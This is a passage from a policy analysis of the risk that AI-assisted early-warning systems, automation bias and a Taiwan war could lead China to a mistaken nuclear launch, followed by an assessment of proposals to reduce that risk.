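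How people treated the AI's advice depended on their knowledge of AI, the difficulty of the task and their confidence in their own judgement. Those who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to reject the advice. People with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew most.

This pattern helps explain why some Chinese writers expect officers to distrust AI while Western critics expect them to trust it too much. Both could be right about different people, or about the same officer before and after a short training course. Thorough knowledge seems to help, but a warning officer may be skilled at operating a detector without knowing how it fails.

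Experience is a weaker protection than one might hope. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Kathleen Mosier and colleagues gave airline pilots in a flight simulator a false message that an engine was on fire. The other instruments did not support the message, but every pilot who received it shut the engine down. Some later remembered confirming signs that had never appeared. Telling pilots that they would have to justify their performance made no significant difference, but those who felt responsible without being told were more likely to check the automation against other instruments and made fewer mistakes.

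In the simulator, pressure from above did not make anyone check more carefully. That is a concern for China's military, which is in the middle of a purge and whose officers are under a lot of such pressure.

Neither experiment applies directly to nuclear decisions. Shutting down an airliner's engine by mistake is a cautious error, because the plane can fly on its remaining engines, but nobody would consider a nuclear launch cautious. The public volunteers also knew that nothing would happen if they misjudged an aircraft. People facing a nuclear decision might look much harder for a reason to doubt the machine, or they might freeze.

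Warning officers also get daily practice in doubting their equipment, at least in the United States, where almost every track they check turns out to be false. With better software, they would get much less of that practice. An officer who has seen a detector be right for five years will probably find it harder to dismiss an alarm than Petrov did in 1983, when his system was new and unreliable.

Xi, who makes the final decision, is not a trained warning officer and has presumably spent very little time watching infrared tracks turn out to be false alarms. The results from 9,000 ordinary adults may therefore be a better guide to his reaction than to the reactions of the officers who brief him.

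## How a crisis could produce a false warning, and proposals to prevent it

A Chinese leader would find a false alarm hardest to dismiss during a war with the United States over Taiwan. American missiles might already be landing in China, and an attack on its missile silos would then seem plausible. Governments and analysts have suggested several ways to reduce the danger, but most would work better in peacetime than in such a war.

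### Does launch-on-warning prevent wars or cause them?

American and Russian officials have long defended their launch-on-warning options as a deterrent, since an attacker might hit only empty silos. Russia's published nuclear doctrine lists reliable data about an incoming ballistic missile attack among the conditions for using nuclear weapons, so Russia evidently wants its opponents to expect an early launch. If the deterrence argument holds for those two countries, it should also hold for China, whose silos are just as easy to find.

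Launch-on-warning may also make a government that fears being disarmed feel less pressure to strike first. Leaders who trust their sensors can wait until the other side has fired.

Critics reply that under this posture a faulty sensor could start a nuclear war. The US government partly accepted this in 2013, when President Obama told the Pentagon to look for ways to rely less on launch under attack while keeping the ability to do it.

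Much of the disagreement comes down to two risks that nobody can measure. Launch-on-warning makes nuclear war less likely in a given year if:

*chance of attack × share of attacks deterred > chance of a convincing false alarm × chance of launching on it*

Suppose the chance of a disarming American attack is one in 10,000 a year and launch-on-warning would halve it. If a convincing false alarm came once every ten years, Chinese leaders would have to launch on fewer than one in 2,000 such alarms for the posture to reduce the overall risk. If the chance of attack were one in 100 a year, the threshold would be one in 20. Whether people favour launch-on-warning or see mostly its danger will therefore depend on how likely they think an American attack is.

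The American and Russian record is only limited evidence that the risk of a mistaken launch is low. Both countries have had working early-warning systems for roughly forty years without one, but if the risk had been 7% a year, they would still have had about one chance in twenty of avoiding a mistaken launch over that period.

The value of launch-on-warning to China depends largely on how many of its missiles would survive an attack without it. If an attacker already expects retaliation from mobile launchers and submarines, launch-on-warning adds little deterrence but still carries the risk of a mistaken launch. The difficulty of finding mobile launchers therefore supports the critics' case, although Chinese leaders may be less confident that their launchers can stay hidden.

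### Three paths from a Taiwan war

If China attacked Taiwan and the United States fought to defend it, a false warning could arise in at least three ways. Each scenario combines documented facts with guesses about what people would do.

| Path to a false warning | Documented | Conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| A conventional strike looks nuclear | Some Chinese missiles can carry either kind of warhead, and infrared sensors cannot tell warheads apart | The United States attacks these missiles, and Beijing concludes that a nuclear attack has begun |
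| A warning satellite goes silent | The United States says it has weapons in orbit, and US intelligence says China has several kinds of anti-satellite weapon | One country disables the other's warning satellite, and the other expects a nuclear attack to follow |
| Alarming pictures make a false launch report believable | China can photograph American bases from space, and warning systems have reported attacks that were not happening | The pictures reach China's nuclear commanders and change how they interpret the report |

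### A conventional strike that looks nuclear

The DF-26 is the missile most likely to cause confusion, as it can reach Guam and carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead. China added 50 in 2025, for a total of 550, according to testimony by the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency reported in The Washington Times (2026). Most are probably for conventional use.

An American commander trying to protect Guam and nearby aircraft carriers would want to destroy DF-26 launchers early, and would have no reliable way to spare the nuclear ones. Leaders in Beijing could see these strikes as the start of a campaign to disarm China.

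Missiles in flight cause a related problem. The US Army's Dark Eagle carries only a conventional warhead, but it rises on a large rocket, so an infrared satellite would detect it much as it would a nuclear missile. It then glides and can turn, which leaves its target uncertain for longer. The US Navy plans to put a version on submarines. The ballistic missiles on American submarines are all nuclear today, but once the navy's version is in service, a Chinese officer who sees a large rocket rise from the sea could wrongly assume that it is nuclear.

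Even so, confusion about warheads seems unlikely by itself to cause a launch within minutes. A few missiles heading for coastal bases can't destroy 320 silos, so Beijing would lose little by waiting to see whether the explosions were nuclear. It would have more reason to hurry if dozens of missiles were heading inland, or if earlier strikes had destroyed nuclear-capable launchers. China would be more likely to raise its nuclear alert level or to decide deliberately to respond to the loss of nuclear missiles, a right Chinese officials have privately reserved. A higher alert would make any later false alarm more dangerous.

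### A warning satellite goes silent

A satellite can stop reporting because of an attack, a jammed radio link or an ordinary fault, and its owner may not know which.

The Defense Intelligence Agency described the Chinese side of this threat in *Challenges to Security in Space*, released on 26 October 2026. *DIA’s Challenges to Security in Space 2026* (Karabashian, 2026) summarises the report for DeepSat, which is developing imaging satellites and so has an interest in the subject. According to this summary, China has ground-based lasers that can damage satellites in low orbit and may have similar weapons in space by the late 2020s.

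Karabashian also lists Chinese anti-satellite missiles for low, medium and high orbits. The U.S. Space Force's *Space Threat Fact Sheet* is more cautious, citing the agency's judgement that China "probably intends" to field weapons able to reach geostationary orbit, where most warning satellites are. The Space Force adds that the Chinese military probably sees attacks on satellites as a way to deter or counter American intervention in a regional conflict. This is good evidence that a Taiwan war could spread to space, but it does not show that China would attack missile-warning satellites in particular.

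China also tested a weapon in orbit that month. A Chinese satellite called Shiyan-33 fired a projectile at a missile launched from Earth, according to three unnamed people quoted by Reuters, which could not establish whether the projectile hit (AsiaOne, *China fired satellite weapon at missile in unprecedented space test, sources say*, 2026). An earlier Reuters report said the test took place a few hundred kilometres up and described the weapon as part of a system for attacking satellites (The Straits Times, *China tested new space weapon in orbit in October, sources say*, 2026). The two accounts are compatible, because a weapon that can hit a missile could also be aimed at a satellite. The Pentagon has confirmed that it knows of a Chinese space-weapon test but has not confirmed the details (Trevithick and Altman, *Pentagon “Aware” Of Chinese Space-Based Weapon Test*, 2026).

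The test is weak evidence of a threat to geostationary warning satellites, which orbit about a hundred times higher. The space security scholar Adam Bower thinks the system might also work further out (Cook 2026, *How China's space weapons could threaten America*). But on the path that uses the least fuel, a weapon needs about five hours to climb from low orbit to geostationary orbit, so the other side might see it coming. The other side would not have that warning if the attack came from a jammer or a hostile satellite already parked nearby.

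An American attack on Chinese satellites would be more dangerous than a Chinese attack on American ones, because China has so few warning satellites. On the timings used earlier, losing its satellite over the Pacific could leave China one and a half minutes, instead of 19, to decide how to respond to an attack from the United States. American weapons are also harder to assess than Chinese ones. Troy Meink, the US Air Force secretary, disclosed in September 2026 that the United States has weapons in orbit, but the US government has not said how many there are or what they can reach.

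China may have increased the risk to its own warning satellites by giving them the same TJS label as other military satellites. In a war, the United States would have good reason to disable satellites that intercept its ships' radio signals, and analysts suspect that some TJS satellites do this. American forces might hit a warning satellite by mistake, or they might hit the intended satellite and leave Chinese officers fearing that the warning satellites were next. In either case, Beijing could interpret an attack meant to protect ships as the start of a nuclear strike. There is no public evidence that either military has planned for this misinterpretation.

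### China's replies and Golden Dome

China has not publicly confirmed the October test. Its embassy in Washington said it was not aware of such a test and declined to say whether China has weapons in space. On 8 December, the defence ministry spokesman Jiang Bin said China opposed "baseless hype of the so-called China space threat", according to China Military Online's *China opposes baseless hype of so-called China space threat* (2026).

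Beijing blames Washington for turning space into a battlefield. The day after Meink's disclosure, a foreign ministry spokesman restated China's opposition to weapons in space (China Daily, *China opposes weaponization of outer space*, 2026). In a position paper of 23 October, the ministry wrote that "States should oppose offensive military policies in outer space". In *US intelligence hypes Chinese, Russian space threats*, an article for the state-run Global Times, Deng (2026) quotes the military commentator Song Zhongping, who accused the United States of exaggerating foreign threats to justify its own weapons. Song cited Golden Dome, the planned American missile defence system, as part of a drive for military superiority.

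Golden Dome could affect launch-on-warning because it is meant to include armed satellites that shoot at missiles as they climb. If these worked, the few Chinese missiles that survived a first strike might not get through, which would give Beijing a reason to fire more missiles early. But missiles launched on warning would have to climb past the same interceptors, so early launch would become less reliable too. Neither effect would come soon. The Space Force hopes for a first test in 2028, and Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation told Reuters that being able to target any place on Earth would take "thousands and thousands of interceptors".

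### Alarming pictures and an ambiguous alert

Chinese satellites in low orbit can photograph any place on Earth within 30 minutes, according to the Defense Intelligence Agency. In a Taiwan war, they would probably show American bombers scattering, tankers gathering and submarines missing from port, even if Washington had no plans for a nuclear attack.

Suppose that image software flags five such changes, each of them twice as likely if a nuclear attack is coming as if it is not. If all five follow from one American order to raise readiness, together they should only double the odds of an attack. Software that treated them as separate evidence would multiply the odds by 32. An infrared satellite then reports a launch. With the sensor error rates and the one-in-a-thousand crisis risk used earlier, the results are:

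| What leaders take into account | Chance that the attack is real |
|---|---|
| Launch report alone | 50% |
| Launch report and pictures, counted as one sign | 66% |
| Launch report and pictures, counted as five signs | 97% |

All the inputs are assumptions, and no public source shows that China feeds this kind of analysis into its nuclear command system. But people can easily make the same mistake without software. In 1983, Petrov had only a report of five missile launches to interpret. If he had also had a list of American bombers on the move, he might have found the report more believable.

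Each side's precautions could also alarm the other. American satellites might detect Chinese launchers leaving their garrisons, and Washington might respond by dispersing more bombers, which Chinese satellites would then photograph.

### Announcing launches in advance

If a country announces its missile tests and space launches in advance, foreign warning officers who detect one already have an innocent explanation for it. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1988 to notify each other of long-range ballistic missile launches, and China has had a similar agreement with Russia since 2009. American officials have pressed Beijing for a notification agreement too, but China suspended arms control talks in July 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan.

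China does give some notice of missile tests, case by case. It tested a missile on 6 July 2026, and several South Pacific countries objected. The foreign ministry replied that it had told countries in the region and other "relevant countries" beforehand, according to Global Times' *'Relevant countries do not need to overinterpret it'* (2026). The report does not name those other countries, so it is unclear whether they included the United States.

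Advance notice of a launch helps only if it reaches the radar crews. In January 1995 Russian crews detected a Norwegian scientific rocket and reported a possible missile from an American submarine. Norway had told Russia about the launch, but the message had not reached the crews. President Boris Yeltsin's aides activated his nuclear briefcase in response to the report.

Notification would also not prevent false alarms caused by missiles fired in a war, since governments don't announce attacks in advance. But it could prevent some false alarms in the tense weeks before a war, and it would cost very little.

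### Two sensors and a visible trail

China could promise never to launch on warning unless both infrared satellites and radar had confirmed the attack. This would prevent a launch on a false alarm like the Soviet one of 1983. Richter and Tom would welcome signs of such a rule, but no government appears to have formally proposed the pledge to Beijing.

A promise to launch on warning only if both satellites and radar detected an attack would be hard to keep, because waiting for radar leaves a minute or two to decide. It would also tell an enemy that destroying either kind of sensor would prevent a launch on warning. China could accept that if it trusted its remaining forces to survive and retaliate later, but then it would have less need for launch-on-warning. Outsiders could not check whether China was keeping the promise. Beijing could also hardly announce its conditions for launching on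 warning while declining to say whether it would ever do so.

A more modest step is to keep every AI assessment traceable to the sensor data behind it. An officer looking at a score of 97% would also see which satellite supplied the data, how old the data was, and that the missile was not yet within range of any radar. Richter and Tom's idea of using fused results only as advice is similar.

In its defence policy law for 2025, the US Congress declared that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", according to *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026). The law mentions the functioning of weapons, the checking of messages from commanders and the human actions needed to carry out a launch, but it does not clearly cover warning data.

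Traceability would stop officers from mistaking one sensor's report for two. It can't make a hurried officer look at the details, and it wouldn't reveal a fault shared by both sensors' software. But China could adopt it alone, without admitting anything about its posture or adding much delay, which makes it more realistic than the two-sensor pledge. There is no public sign that China has done so.

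### Leaving warning satellites alone

In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to tell each other immediately about signs of interference with their missile-warning systems that could create a risk of nuclear war. Washington and Beijing have no equivalent agreement. James Acton and two Carnegie colleagues proposed in 2021 that the United States, Russia and China keep their spacecraft at a distance from one another's high-altitude satellites. Each country could check compliance by tracking the others' satellites, and a violation would give some notice of a physical attack. The rule would be less effective against lasers and jamming.

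China and Russia have promoted a broader commitment not to be the first to place weapons in space. The Defense Intelligence Agency called their proposals "unverifiable" in its October report, according to Free Press Journal's *China's Growing Space Weapons Arsenal Threatens US Satellite Security*. The commitment would also not cover ground-based missiles and lasers. It has come too late, with the United States acknowledging weapons in orbit and China reportedly testing one.

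A narrow promise to spare warning satellites would be more useful, but China would first have to say which of its TJS satellites watch for missiles, giving up a cover story it has kept for years. The United States might suspect China of putting other military equipment on the protected satellites. Each side might also want to disable the other's warning satellites for conventional military reasons, since they help missile defences.

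### Staying off alert until a crisis

China could keep its silo missiles unready in peacetime and prepare them for early launch only when leaders see a threat. This resembles the foreign ministry's description of a "moderate" alert that rises under nuclear threat. Several countries without nuclear weapons, including New Zealand and Switzerland, go further and have long used the United Nations to urge all nuclear powers to lower the readiness of their forces.

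Keeping warheads off the missiles would prevent most mistaken launches in peacetime, when a real attack is least likely. It would offer almost no protection in a Taiwan war, because China would probably have raised its alert level by then. Moving warheads to the silos could also alarm Washington. Storing them nearby would avoid long convoys, but Washington might then worry more about how fast China could arm the missiles.

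China may already be doing this, since by public estimates it has few warheads left for its silos, but Beijing has not promised to continue.

### The AI dialogue and incident channel

During President Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Their statements, as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), match closely, except that the White House used President Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", where Beijing used "AI".

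In principle, the channel could help if AI software caused an alarming event, such as a false report of an attack or an AI agent breaking into a military network. One government could quickly tell the other that it had not ordered what was happening. But neither statement defines an incident or mentions nuclear warning, and a government would be very reluctant to admit during a crisis that its warning software had failed.

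The next meeting of the dialogue was due by November. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen that month, but neither government appears to have said whether this counted as the meeting or whether the channel is working.

The two countries also agreed in September to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), and this less noticed part of the agreement may be more useful. Existing links have failed for political reasons. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Even if both sides answered, a call would be of little use in the four minutes that a submarine attack might leave, but Chinese leaders might have time to call and ask in the 19 minutes after an apparent launch from the United States.
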